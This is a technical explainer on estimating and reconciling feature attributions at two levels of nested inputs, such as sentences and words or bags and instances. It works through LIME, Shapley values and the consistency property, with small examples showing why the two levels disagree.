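# Explaining nested inputs at two levels: how the scores of wholes and of their parts are estimated and made to agree

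## What is a nested input, and what does an attribution at each level say?

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. A trained model takes an input, such as a text or a photograph, and returns a prediction, usually a probability for each of several classes. An attribution method gives each feature (a word of the text, a patch of the photograph) a number, called its attribution, that measures how much the feature contributed to the prediction. The attribution is positive if the feature raised the model's score for the class in question and negative if it lowered it. Many inputs are nested, meaning that their features consist of smaller features, as sentences consist of words. One can then compute attributions for the sentences, the words or both, and the two sets describe the same prediction at different levels of detail.

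Model-agnostic methods treat the model as a black box, feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. *Explaining Black-box Model Predictions via Two-level Nested Feature Attributions with Consistency Property* (Yoshikawa, Kimura and colleagues, 2024) points out that customers of a cloud service must use such methods because they can see neither the model nor its training data.

An attribution describes what a model responds to, whether or not a person would accept it as a reason. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a model that predicts flu from a patient's history. Sneezing and headache count for the prediction, the absence of fatigue counts against it, and a doctor who sees this list can judge whether to believe the model. Such a list can also discredit a model. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts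 about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the attributions fell on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

### Wholes and their parts

A nested input has high-level features (the wholes) and low-level features (their parts), and each low-level feature belongs to exactly one high-level feature. In a document, the sentences are high-level features and the words are low-level features. In a photograph, the high-level features can be regions, and the low-level features can be the small patches inside each region. The grouping need not be built into the model. For example, a language model receives a product review as one sequence of words, but a person who wants to understand the model's verdict will still think in sentences.

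Multiple instance learning also uses nested inputs. The model receives a set, or "bag", of "instances", and the training data contain a label for each bag but none for its instances. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, state the usual assumption that each instance $k$ has a label $y_k$ of 0 or 1, unknown during training, and that the bag's label is $Y = \max_k y_k$. One positive instance is therefore enough to make the bag positive. Yoshikawa and colleagues built bags of three to five photographs and labelled a bag positive if at least one photograph contained a cat. Each photograph is a high-level feature, and its low-level features are superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels produced by a segmentation algorithm. If the model works as intended, the highest-scoring photograph should contain a cat, and the highest-scoring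 superpixel should show part of the cat.

A user may want to know whether an instance mattered and which class it supported. Early, Evers and Ramchurn (2022), in *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning*, observe that these questions have the same answer under the standard assumption, since only positive instances matter. With several positive classes, knowing that an instance mattered is not enough to identify the class it supported, so a method has to give each instance a signed score for each class. Many multiple-instance models average their instances using learned attention weights, which people often read as explanations. These weights are never negative and are the same for every class, so they can show that an instance mattered but not which class it supported.

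In digital pathology, both levels matter. A whole-slide image is a high-resolution scan of a tissue specimen and can hold billions of pixels. Pathologists usually record a diagnosis for the slide, not for its tiles. *Multiple Instance Learning for WSI* (Afonso, Bhawsar and colleagues, 2024) describes the two resulting tasks, which are to predict the condition from the slide and to find which cell morphologies at tile level are associated with it. *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* presents multiple instance learning as the way to train on such data without outlining every lesion by hand. The slide is the bag, its tiles are the instances, and the reported diagnosis is the label.

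Pathologists examine both tissue architecture and cellular composition, as *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) notes, but a heatmap over patches mainly helps them find where to look. According to *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026), heatmaps show which regions mattered to the model but not which histological features were responsible, so someone must work that out by laborious and subjective inspection. The method in *A Graph-Based Framework for Interpretable Whole Slide Image Analysis* (2025) highlights the important regions and also scores measurements of the cell nuclei within them. For one tumour sample, a raised density of necrotic nuclei and the absence of non-neoplastic ones drove the prediction, and pathologists routinely grade by these same features. The scores are for summary measurements, not single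 cells, but a pathologist can still use them to work in the natural order, from the decisive region to the cells in it.

### Notation, masks and queries

Let an input $x$ have $J$ high-level features (wholes) $x_1, \dots, x_J$, and let the $j$-th have $D_j$ low-level features (parts), for a total of $D^\dagger = \sum_j D_j$ parts. The high-level attribution (HiFA) of whole $j$ is $\alpha_j$, and the low-level attribution (LoFA) of part $d$ in whole $j$ is $\beta_{jd}$. For a review of two sentences, $\alpha_1$ is the contribution of the first sentence and $\beta_{13}$ is the contribution of its third word.

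Black-box methods estimate these numbers by hiding features and watching the output. A mask is a list of zeros and ones in which 1 keeps a feature and 0 hides it. The high-level mask $z^H$ has $J$ entries and the low-level mask $z^L$ has $D^\dagger$. A mask function, $\phi^H_x$ or $\phi^L_x$, turns the mask into an input that the model can process by replacing whatever the mask hides with something uninformative. Ribeiro and colleagues grey out superpixels. Yoshikawa and colleagues replace a hidden word with the language model's mask token, and hide a sentence by masking all its words. Early and colleagues use a cleaner method for bags. They remove the instance entirely, which works because a multiple-instance model accepts bags of any size.

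Each run of the model on a masked input is a query, and for a large model the queries account for most of the computation. Hiding one square patch at a time takes $1 + (L/w)^2$ queries for an image of side $L$ and patches of side $w$ (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026, *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*). The paper's whole-slide images start at 26,880 pixels per side, and a square image of that size with 224-pixel patches would take 14,401 queries. Larger patches require fewer queries but can miss a small piece of relevant tissue. The paper's method starts with large squares and subdivides only those whose removal lowers the score appreciably. On whole slides, it needs a median of 176 queries.

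A matrix $M$ links the two levels. It has $J$ rows and $D^\dagger$ columns, and its entry in row $j$ and column $d$ is 1 if low-level feature $d$ belongs to whole $j$ and 0 otherwise. Each part belongs to exactly one whole, so each column contains exactly one 1. Let $\beta^\dagger$ be the vector of all the LoFAs. The product $M\beta^\dagger$ then gives the sum of the LoFAs within each whole. The transpose turns a high-level mask $z^H$ into the low-level mask $M^\top z^H$, which hides all the parts of every hidden whole.

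### LIME

The simplest estimate of a feature's contribution is the drop in the output when one hides that feature alone. Early and colleagues explain why this can fail. Suppose a bag holds two photographs of cats. Removing either one leaves the other in the bag, so the prediction hardly changes and both photographs appear irrelevant. To see their effect, one has to hide them in various combinations.

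LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is the method of Ribeiro and colleagues for doing so. It hides random sets of features and uses a regression to separate their effects:

1. Draw $N$ masks $z_1, \dots, z_N$, choosing at random how many features to keep and which ones.
2. Turn each mask into a masked input, query the model and record the output $y_n$.
3. Give each mask a weight $\pi_n = \exp(-D_n^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D_n$ is the distance between the masked input and the original and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off. Inputs close to the original count for more.
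4. Find the coefficients $w$ that minimise $\sum_n \pi_n (y_n - w \cdot z_n)^2$, with at most $K$ of them different from zero.

The fitted formula $w \cdot z$ is a surrogate model, a simple approximation of the black box near one input, and its coefficients are the attributions. LIME limits the explanation to $K$ features because readers can't take in hundreds of weights. It first selects the features with Lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

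Nothing in these steps depends on the size of the features, so the same procedure works at both levels. Yoshikawa and colleagues write the two surrogates as

$$e^H(z^H) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \alpha_j z^H_j, \qquad e^L(z^L) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \sum_{d=1}^{D_j} \beta_{jd} z^L_{jd}.$$

They fit the first to $N_H$ queries with whole sentences or photographs hidden, and the second to $N_L$ queries with words or superpixels hidden. They penalize large coefficients instead of strictly limiting the number of coefficients.

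Ribeiro and colleagues describe two limits of a linear surrogate on masks. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no set of coefficients will describe it well, though the error of the fit gives some indication of this. The choice of features can also make a correct explanation impossible. For example, a model that calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro" responds to a property of the whole picture, which a list of present and absent superpixels cannot express. In 2016, an explanation of a random forest (a vote among decision trees) with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop, and one for Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

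### The Shapley value

The other estimator comes from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to divide a joint profit among the players who earned it. Lloyd Shapley proposed his solution in 1953. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it through a random queue in which every order of the players is equally likely. Each player's value is the average amount by which the profit grows when that player joins those already there.

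Let $N$ now stand for the set of $n$ players and $v(S)$ for the profit that a group $S$ of them can earn without the others. The value of player $i$ is

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is what $i$ adds to the group $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. The members of $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ orders and the players after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders, out of $n!$ orders in total.

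Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022) work through a three-player game in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*. Alone, players 1, 2 and 3 earn 7, 11 and 14. Players 1 and 2 together earn 18, players 1 and 3 earn 21, players 2 and 3 earn 23, and all three earn 25.

Each player comes first in two of the six orders, second in two (once after each of the others) and last in two. What the player adds depends on who is already there:

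| Player | Adds when first | Adds when second | Adds when last | Average over the six orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 7 | 7 after player 2, 7 after player 3 | 2 | 5.33 |
| Player 2 | 11 | 11 after player 1, 9 after player 3 | 4 | 8.33 |
| Player 3 | 14 | 14 after player 1, 12 after player 2 | 7 | 11.33 |

In every order, the three additions sum to 25, the profit of the full group, so the averages also sum to 25 before rounding. This property is called efficiency. The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the profit that satisfies efficiency and three other properties: symmetry (players who add the same amount to every group receive the same amount), the null-player property (a player who never adds anything receives nothing) and linearity (the values for the sum of two games are the sums of the values for each).

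To explain a prediction, we treat the features as players and define $v(S)$ as the model's output with only the features in $S$, minus its output with none. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines the output without a feature as the average output expected given the remaining features. Most models cannot handle missing values, so in practice we approximate this average, for instance by replacing missing features with values from other data or with a fixed value. The attributions then add up to the prediction for the full input minus the prediction for an empty one.

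An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of features. That is $2^n$ queries, more than a million for a text of twenty words. One remedy is to sample some of the orders of arrival and average over those. Lundberg and Lee found another, Kernel SHAP, which connects the Shapley value with LIME. They proved that the weighted regression in LIME returns exactly the Shapley values if it runs over all masks, drops the limit on the number of coefficients, includes a constant term and gives a mask that keeps $s$ of $n$ features the weight

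$$\pi(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}.$$

With ten features, a mask that keeps one of them has weight 0.1 and a mask that keeps five has weight of about 0.0014. The empty and full masks have infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match the model on those two masks. In practice, one fits the regression to a sample of the masks. Early and colleagues object that these weights depend only on how many features a mask keeps. Removing a single decisive photograph from a bag can flip the label, even though removing many uninformative ones may change nothing. Their method, MILLI (Multiple Instance Learning Local Interpretations), ranks the instances by testing each one alone, then uses the ranking to choose and weight the masks.

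### A three-word example and four routes to two-level scores

Consider a text of three words. Sentence A holds words 1 and 2, and sentence B holds word 3. The model outputs 1 if all three words are present and 0 otherwise, so that $f = z_1 z_2 z_3$ for a word mask $(z_1, z_2, z_3)$. In the notation above, $J = 2$, $D_1 = 2$, $D_2 = 1$, and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

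No word has any effect by itself, so the whole output is an interaction, which is the part of a joint effect left after subtracting the separate effects. The three words have eight possible masks, and the two sentences have four. The sentence masks (1,1), (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0) correspond to the word masks (1,1,1), (1,1,0), (0,0,1) and (0,0,0). The other four word masks hide just one of the two words in sentence A, so a method that hides only whole sentences never uses them.

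There are four ways to score both the sentences and the words. Separate estimation runs LIME or a Shapley method twice, once masking sentences and once masking words. Bottom-up estimation scores the words and adds up the scores within each sentence. Top-down estimation scores the sentences and divides each score among the words. Joint estimation fits both sets of scores at once under the consistency property, which requires each HiFA to equal the sum of the LoFAs of its parts. Yoshikawa and colleagues use joint estimation in their method C2FA (Consistent Two-level Feature Attribution). Lundberg and Lee use "consistency" for a different requirement, that a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context.

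## How should the score of a whole relate to the scores of its parts?

Suppose an explanation scores every sentence and every word of a review. Yoshikawa and colleagues require each sentence's score to equal the sum of its words' scores. They also test whether the highest-scoring word lies in the highest-scoring sentence. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, instead want a phrase's score to differ from the sum of its words' scores, so that a reader can see what the combination itself contributes.

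### Equality of sums

Yoshikawa and colleagues write their consistency property as

$$\alpha_j = \sum_{d=1}^{D_j} \beta_{jd} \quad \text{for every } j,$$

or $\alpha = M\beta^\dagger$ in matrix form. They derive it from the linearity of the two surrogate models. Take any sentence mask $z^H$ and the word mask $M^\top z^H$, which hides the same text. The surrogates then predict

$$e^H(z^H) = \sum_j \alpha_j z^H_j, \qquad e^L(M^\top z^H) = \sum_j z^H_j \sum_d \beta_{jd}.$$

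The masked text is the same in both cases, so the predictions should be equal. If the mask keeps only sentence $j$, the left-hand formula gives $\alpha_j$ and the right-hand formula gives the sum of that sentence's LoFAs. Conversely, if these two values are equal for every sentence, the surrogates agree on all such pairs of masks.

This argument is about the surrogates, not the black box. Two linear approximations of one function can differ at a point where the function has a single value, and these two are fitted to very different data. A text of two sentences and twenty words has about a million word masks, only four of which keep or hide each sentence as a unit. The sentence surrogate is therefore fitted without nearly all the masks that shape the word surrogate. Yoshikawa and colleagues expect the property to hold, observe that in practice it often doesn't, and impose it as a constraint.

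For an additive model, nobody has to impose anything. Let the output be

$$f(z) = c + \sum_j \sum_d b_{jd} z_{jd}.$$

Hiding word $d$ of sentence $j$ lowers the output by $b_{jd}$, whatever else is hidden, and hiding the whole sentence lowers it by $\sum_d b_{jd}$. The Shapley values equal these drops. Given enough masks, a regression with a constant term and no penalty also recovers them at either level. For all three kinds of score, then, a sentence's score equals the sum of its words' scores.

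A group's Shapley value can equal the sum of its features' Shapley values even if the model is not fully additive. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) compare treating groups of features as the players with computing a Shapley value for each feature and adding up the values in each group. They prove that the results agree under two conditions. The model must be a sum of functions that each use the features of only one group, though features within a group may interact freely, and the groups must be statistically independent. Independence matters because Jullum and colleagues, like Lundberg and Lee, average over hidden features given the visible ones, so a visible feature in one group can change the distribution of a hidden feature in another. They add that real applications rarely meet these conditions, though the two results can agree without them.

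Their simulations with ten features and a linear model support this. The two results differed when groups were correlated, but adding products of two features from different groups did not make them differ. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) explains why. Two-way interactions between groups cancel in the difference between a group's Shapley importance and the sum over its features, leaving only higher-order interactions. For example, if two words in one sentence interact with one word in another, each sentence receives half of the effect and each word receives a third, so the words in the first sentence together receive two thirds, more than the sentence itself. This does not explain one result of Jullum and colleagues, in which a non-linear model gave large differences even for independent features, although its interactions also joined only two features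 at a time. They estimated the expected outputs from 1,000 random draws, so sampling error may be the cause.

Equality of sums lets a user break a sentence's score down by word and know that nothing is missing or counted twice. If two sentences contribute 0.5 and 0.3 to a prediction, for example, the word scores in the first sum to 0.5. But this gives only $J$ equations, one per sentence, for $D^\dagger$ word scores, so $D^\dagger - J$ of the scores remain free. Top-down LIME, a baseline in the experiments of Yoshikawa and colleagues, scores the sentences with LIME, draws each word's score at random around the score of its sentence, and then changes one word's score to make the total match the sentence's score. The sums match exactly, but the word scores carry no information about which words in the sentence mattered.

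### Agreement of order

Yoshikawa and colleagues motivate their method with a contradiction in rankings rather than in sums. When the scores of photographs and superpixels are estimated separately, the highest-ranked photograph in a bag may not contain the most influential superpixel. A user who opens that photograph to see what decided the prediction would then miss that superpixel.

Even when each sentence's score equals the sum of its words' scores, the highest-scoring sentence may not contain the highest-scoring word. For example, if the first sentence of a review has ten words that score 0.05 each and the second has a single word that scores 0.3, the sentences score 0.5 and 0.3. The first sentence scores higher, but the top word is in the second. Negative scores can cause the same mismatch. A sentence with one word at 0.4 and another at −0.4 scores zero, even if no other word in the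 review reaches 0.4.

The scores of wholes and parts can also agree in order without the parts' scores adding up to the whole's. For example, two one-word sentences might score 0.9 and 0.1 while their words score 0.2 and 0.1, respectively. The order agrees, but the first sentence's score is far from the sum of its word scores.

Equal sums guarantee that the order agrees if no word score is negative and one sentence scores far more than the others. The best word in sentence $j$ scores at least the average, $\alpha_j / D_j$, and no word in another sentence $k$ can score more than $\alpha_k$. The order must therefore agree if $\alpha_j / D_j$ exceeds every other $\alpha_k$. This condition is demanding, because a ten-word sentence would have to score more than ten times as much as any other. In the experiments of Yoshikawa and colleagues, methods with matching sums still disagreed on order for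 many inputs.

Such a disagreement need not be an error. If the model in the ten-word example is additive and the word scores are its coefficients, every score at both levels is exactly right, and a method that forced the orders to agree would have to misstate at least one score. Whether a mismatch is suspicious depends on the task. If only one photograph in a bag shows a cat, the top superpixel should lie in that photograph, and a mismatch suggests a bad estimate. A review can be positive because of many mild words, and a mismatch there is unremarkable. Agreement between the orders helps readers navigate, because the top word of the top sentence is then also the top word of the whole text.

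### Removing one word or both

Jin and colleagues write the drop in the output after removing a phrase $p$ as $s(x) - s(x_{-p}; 0_p)$, where $s$ is the model's output and $0_p$ stands for padding tokens in place of the phrase. Consider two words and an output of either 0 or 1, with both words present at the start:

| Rule the model follows | Drop without word 1 | Drop without word 2 | Sum of the two | Drop without both |
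|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either word suffices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The output requires both words | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

*Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2023) gives examples of both rules in language. In "This movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective can signal a negative review, so one must mask both to remove the signal. In "raining cats and dogs", the sense of heavy rain depends on all four words, and masking any one destroys it.

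Both rows of the table are cases of one formula, since any function of two masked words has the form $f = a + b_1 z_1 + b_2 z_2 + c z_1 z_2$, where $c$ is the interaction. Removing word 1 lowers $f$ by $b_1 + c$, removing word 2 lowers it by $b_2 + c$, and removing both lowers it by $b_1 + b_2 + c$. The sum of the parts' scores therefore exceeds the whole's score by $c$. If either word suffices, $b_1 = b_2 = 1$ and $c = -1$. If the output requires both, $b_1 = b_2 = 0$ and $c = 1$.

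The Shapley value gives half of $c$ to each word, so their scores always add up to $b_1 + b_2 + c$. In both rows, each word receives 0.5 and the pair receives 1. The word scores now sum to the pair's score, but the two opposite rules get identical explanations at both levels. A user could not tell from these scores whether deleting one word would change the prediction.

No other choice of word scores avoids the problem. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines Sensitivity-n, which requires the attributions of any $n$ features to add up to the change in output from removing them. According to *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), no attribution method satisfies this exactly for every $n$. The first row of the table shows why, since both scores must be 0 for $n = 1$ but must add up to 1 for $n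 = 2$. The consistency property is easier to satisfy because it restricts only the sums over whole sentences, and any sentence score can be split into word scores that add up to it.

You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, measure how far word-level scores must fall short. Their insertion error for a set of features is the gap between the real effect of inserting the set into an empty input and the sum of its scores. For two words that the model requires together, with scores $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the total error over all sets is

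$$|\beta_1| + |\beta_2| + |1 - \beta_1 - \beta_2|,$$

which is never less than 1. They then study a sum of two products that share a third of the features. The lower bound on the total error that they computed grew roughly exponentially with the number of features.

Scoring groups of features removes the error. You et al. prove that a polynomial with $m$ terms needs at most $m$ groups, each of which counts only when all its members are present. These groups can overlap, and in the case with shared features they must. But the wholes of a nested input cannot overlap, so adding sentence scores to word scores captures an interaction only if the sentence boundaries fit it.

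### Phrase scores that differ from the sum

Jin and colleagues make non-additivity a requirement, and note that Murdoch, Liu and Yu suggested it in 2018. Their example is the phrase "not interesting". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sentiment model gives −0.2 for "not" alone, 0.8 for "interesting" alone, −0.7 for the phrase and 0 for neither word. The interaction is then −0.7 − (−0.2 + 0.8) = −1.3. Three ways of scoring the words give quite different pictures:

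| Score | "not" | "interesting" | Sum | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word alone | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| Shapley value | −0.85 | 0.15 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Removal from the phrase | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 | −0.7 |

Removal gives "interesting" a negative score, because the phrase becomes less negative without it. The Shapley values add up, but they mix each word's own effect with the effect of the pair. Jin and colleagues want the scores to show a positive word becoming part of a negative phrase, and scoring each word alone does this. They call the difference between the phrase's score and the scores of its separate parts the surplus from combining them. To measure this surplus in a real sentence, they score each phrase independently of its context by averaging over other words that could surround it.

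The table also shows that non-additivity alone is not enough. The phrase scores 1.3 more than the sum of its words' scores when the words are scored by removal, and 1.3 less when each is scored alone. A gap between whole and parts therefore reveals an interaction only if the reader knows how the parts were scored. Taken literally, the requirement also demands a gap for every phrase, which is wrong because the surplus should be zero when a model simply adds the effects of two words.

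*A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends this approach to words that are not adjacent. In one of its examples, a model judges whether one statement follows from another, and the combination that matters is "has a" with "available". These words stand apart in the input, so no phrase of adjacent words can isolate their combined effect.

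Zheng and colleagues call any difference between a group's score and the sum of its members' scores a conflict of attributions, and argue for accepting it rather than forcing the scores to agree. They show that the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the features in it. They define the score of a group $S$ using only interactions that contain every member of $S$. An interaction among a larger set of features $T$ contributes the fraction $|S|/|T|$ of its effect. For example, if a model stores an idiom as an interaction among five tokens, the pair "rain" and "-ing" receives two fifths of the effect. The conflict comes entirely from interactions that include some but not all members of the group.

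This score measures something narrower than a HiFA does. Zheng and colleagues prove that a group scores zero if even one member never affects the output. A long sentence would therefore score zero if the model ignored one "the", however strongly the other words moved the prediction. The score is better suited to checking whether a model uses a group as a unit. To check this, they compute the share of all the interaction strength involving the group's members that comes from interactions containing the whole group. In BERT-large, a language model they trained further to classify sentiment, the share was 0.743 for "mesmerizing performances" and 0.425 for "rivaling blair", which cuts the film title "Blair Witch" in two.

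Yoshikawa and colleagues acknowledge that their requirement that the sums match may make the scores at both levels worse if a model reacts very differently to hidden sentences and to partly hidden ones. They recommend monitoring how well each surrogate fits its queries, since the fit is likely to deteriorate in such cases. An explanation can also make the scores add up without hiding the interaction by listing it as a separate term. For "not interesting", the scores are then −0.2 for "not", 0.8 for "interesting" and −1.3 for their combination, which add up to −0.7. This becomes unwieldy for longer phrases, because ten words have 1,013 possible combinations of two or more.

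## Why do separately estimated scores contradict each other?

Yoshikawa and colleagues give two reasons why separately estimated HiFAs and LoFAs fail to add up. There may be too few queries for accurate estimates, or the model may have missingness bias, meaning that it responds to how features are hidden as well as to their absence. Both problems are real, but the scores can contradict each other even if we query every possible mask and the output depends only on which words are present.

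### Interaction and different masks

We again use the three-word text, with words 1 and 2 in sentence A, word 3 in sentence B, and the output $f = z_1 z_2 z_3$. We fit both surrogates by least squares with equal weights and no penalty. Neither surrogate has a constant term, as in the formulas of Yoshikawa and colleagues.

There are four sentence masks. Each sentence is present in two of them, both are present in one, and only that one gives an output of 1. The error is smallest when

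$$2\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 1, \qquad \alpha_1 + 2\alpha_2 = 1,$$

so each sentence scores 1/3. Among the eight word masks, each word is present in four and each pair of words in two. The first word's equation is therefore

$$4\beta_{11} + 2\beta_{12} + 2\beta_{21} = 1,$$

and the other two have the same form, so every word scores 1/8. The word scores sum to 1/4 in sentence A and 1/8 in sentence B, against 1/3 for each sentence.

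Sentence B and its only word are the same feature, since hiding either one produces the same text, but they score 1/3 and 1/8. A joint fit would have to give both the same score. The separate scores differ because word 3 matters only when words 1 and 2 are both present, and half of the sentence masks keep both, but only a quarter of the word masks do. The gap grows quickly with the length of sentence A. If A had ten words and the model required all of them, sentence B would still score 1/3, but its word would score 1/6144.

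Part of the disagreement comes from the missing constant term. Without one, a surrogate must predict 0 for the empty text, and any output that the model gives regardless of the words ends up in the coefficients. The table shows the fits for three models, again with every mask and equal weights:

| Model | Constant term | Sentence A | Words 1 and 2, summed | Sentence B | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
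| Requires all three words | No | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/8 |
| Requires all three words | Yes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Any one word suffices | No | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Any one word suffices | Yes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Always outputs 1 | No | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Always outputs 1 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model whose output does not depend on its input gets contradictory scores if the surrogates lack a constant term. Adding the term fixes this and also happens to reconcile the scores for sentence A in the other two models, but the scores for sentence B and its word still contradict each other.

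Suppose the scores are estimated with a constant term, and the output rises by 1 when $t$ particular words, spread over $k$ sentences, are all present. Each of the words then scores $1/2^{t-1}$, and each of the sentences scores $1/2^{k-1}$. The score of a sentence that holds $s$ of the words equals the sum of its words' scores only if $s = 2^{t-k}$. Pairs of words always meet this condition, whether or not they share a sentence, so two-way interactions cause no disagreement here, as with sums of Shapley values. Larger interactions usually do. For example, if the output rises by 1 only when all four words of "raining cats and dogs" are present, the sentence that contains them scores 1, but the words score 1/8 each and sum to 1/2.

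Methods also differ in how they draw masks. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), LIME for text is equally likely to remove any number of distinct words, from one to all of them. Yoshikawa and colleagues instead keep or hide each feature independently, with equal probability. For a text of twenty different words, LIME's procedure keeps at least fifteen of them in 25% of its masks, while theirs does so in 2%. Two word-level fits to the same model can therefore describe its behaviour on quite different texts. In the running example, LIME's procedure would always remove at least one word, so every output and every score would be 0 unless one added the original text to the sample.

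Weights are another source of disagreement. Yoshikawa and colleagues weight masks with a cosine kernel, which compares each mask with the mask that keeps everything. The cosine between the two is $\sqrt{k/n}$ if the mask keeps $k$ of $n$ features. Hiding sentence B keeps one of two sentences (a cosine of 0.71) but two of three words (a cosine of 0.82), so the same masked text gets different weights in the two fits. Changing the weights can even change a score's sign. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), the score of the word "came" went from negative to positive as the bandwidth, which controls how fast weights fall with distance, rose from about 0.1 to above 0.2. These bandwidths are far below the default of 25 used in normal practice.

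### Too few queries

In practice nobody queries every mask of a long text. If there are fewer queries than words, infinitely many sets of word scores fit equally well. Suppose we have only two queries for the three-word text, the full text (output 1) and the text without word 3 (output 0). The surrogate fits both exactly if

$$\beta_{11} + \beta_{12} + \beta_{21} = 1, \qquad \beta_{11} + \beta_{12} = 0.$$

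Word 3 then scores 1, while words 1 and 2 can have any scores that add up to zero. If the second query had hidden word 1 instead, word 1 would have scored 1, and the scores of words 2 and 3 would have added up to zero. So chance decides which sentence appears to contain the decisive word. Both fits have zero error, so the fitting error, which Yoshikawa and colleagues recommend monitoring, is a useful warning only when there are clearly more queries than features.

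The shortage of queries is usually much worse for parts than for wholes. A bag of five photographs has 32 masks, and twenty random queries cover about fifteen of them. The superpixels in those photographs have far more combinations. In one example from Yoshikawa and colleagues, LIME had 20 queries for the photographs and 50 for the superpixels. It gave the highest HiFA to the photograph with the cat but gave high LoFAs to superpixels in other photographs. The scores contradicted each other because the photograph scores were good and the superpixel scores were mostly noise. A similar difference appears in text. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020) cites a finding by Zafar and colleagues that sentence scores are more robust and vary less than word scores, and reports an independent confirmation.

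The noise is large enough to affect ordinary use of LIME. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME repeatedly on the same case from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 new samples each time, and the five selected features changed from run to run. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) compared explanations of text classifiers at various sample sizes with those at the default of 5,000. It warns against samples as small as 500, which some earlier studies had used, and concludes that the right number depends on the dataset. Yoshikawa and colleagues deliberately use far fewer queries, starting at 50 for the words of a review.

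*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* proves that LIME's scores settle around fixed values as the number of samples grows. More queries therefore make the scores at each level more stable, but each level has its own fixed values, and the theorem does not guarantee that they agree. In the running example, these values are 1/3 for sentence B and 1/8 for its word.

### Penalties

When many sets of scores fit equally well, a penalty on large coefficients picks one of them. Yoshikawa and colleagues use an $\ell_2$ (ridge) penalty, which is the sum of squared coefficients. In the two-query example, a very small ridge penalty gives word 3 a score of 1 and the others 0.

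A penalty can also create a contradiction where none existed. Let the model be additive, with words 1 and 2 contributing 0.5 each and word 3 contributing 1, so that each sentence contributes exactly 1. We query every mask at both levels and minimise the mean squared error plus a quarter of the sum of squared coefficients:

| | Sentence A | Words 1 and 2 | Sum of words 1 and 2 | Sentence B | Word 3 |
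|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True contribution | 1 | 0.5 each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score with the penalty | 0.75 | 0.45 each | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The penalty grows with the sum of squared coefficients, so one large coefficient adds more to it than several small ones with the same total. At the true values, sentence A adds $1^2 = 1$ to the sum of squares, but its two words add only $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. The word fit therefore keeps more of A's effect than the sentence fit does. The sentence scores correctly show a tie, while the word scores make A look more important than B. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) also warns that LIME's weighted ridge regression can skew its estimates.

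The number of queries also changes the strength of the penalty, because Yoshikawa and colleagues add up the squared errors over all queries instead of averaging them. If the penalty setting is the same for 5 sentence queries and 50 word queries, the penalty per query is ten times as strong at the sentence level. Tuning the two settings separately, as they do, can offset this difference, but they choose each setting from only two values, 0.1 and 1.

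Lasso, which LIME can use to select features, penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Splitting an effect among several words leaves this sum unchanged, but small effects can disappear. When the model has a constant term and is fitted to every possible mask with equal weights, Lasso moves each coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.06 and a sentence has ten words that contribute 0.05 each, the sentence as a single feature scores 0.44 (0.50 − 0.06), while each word scores zero. Limiting an explanation to a few words has a similar effect. According to *S-LIME*, the Lasso penalty also makes selecting irrelevant features more likely when there are few samples.

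### Missingness bias

The eight outputs in the running example could also come from a model that ignores the words and returns 1 for an intact text and 0 for any text that contains a mask token. Because its outputs are the same as those of a model that needs all three words, its scores are the same too, including the contradiction over sentence B. A surrogate fitted to these outputs therefore cannot show whether the model is responding to an interaction among words or to the masking.

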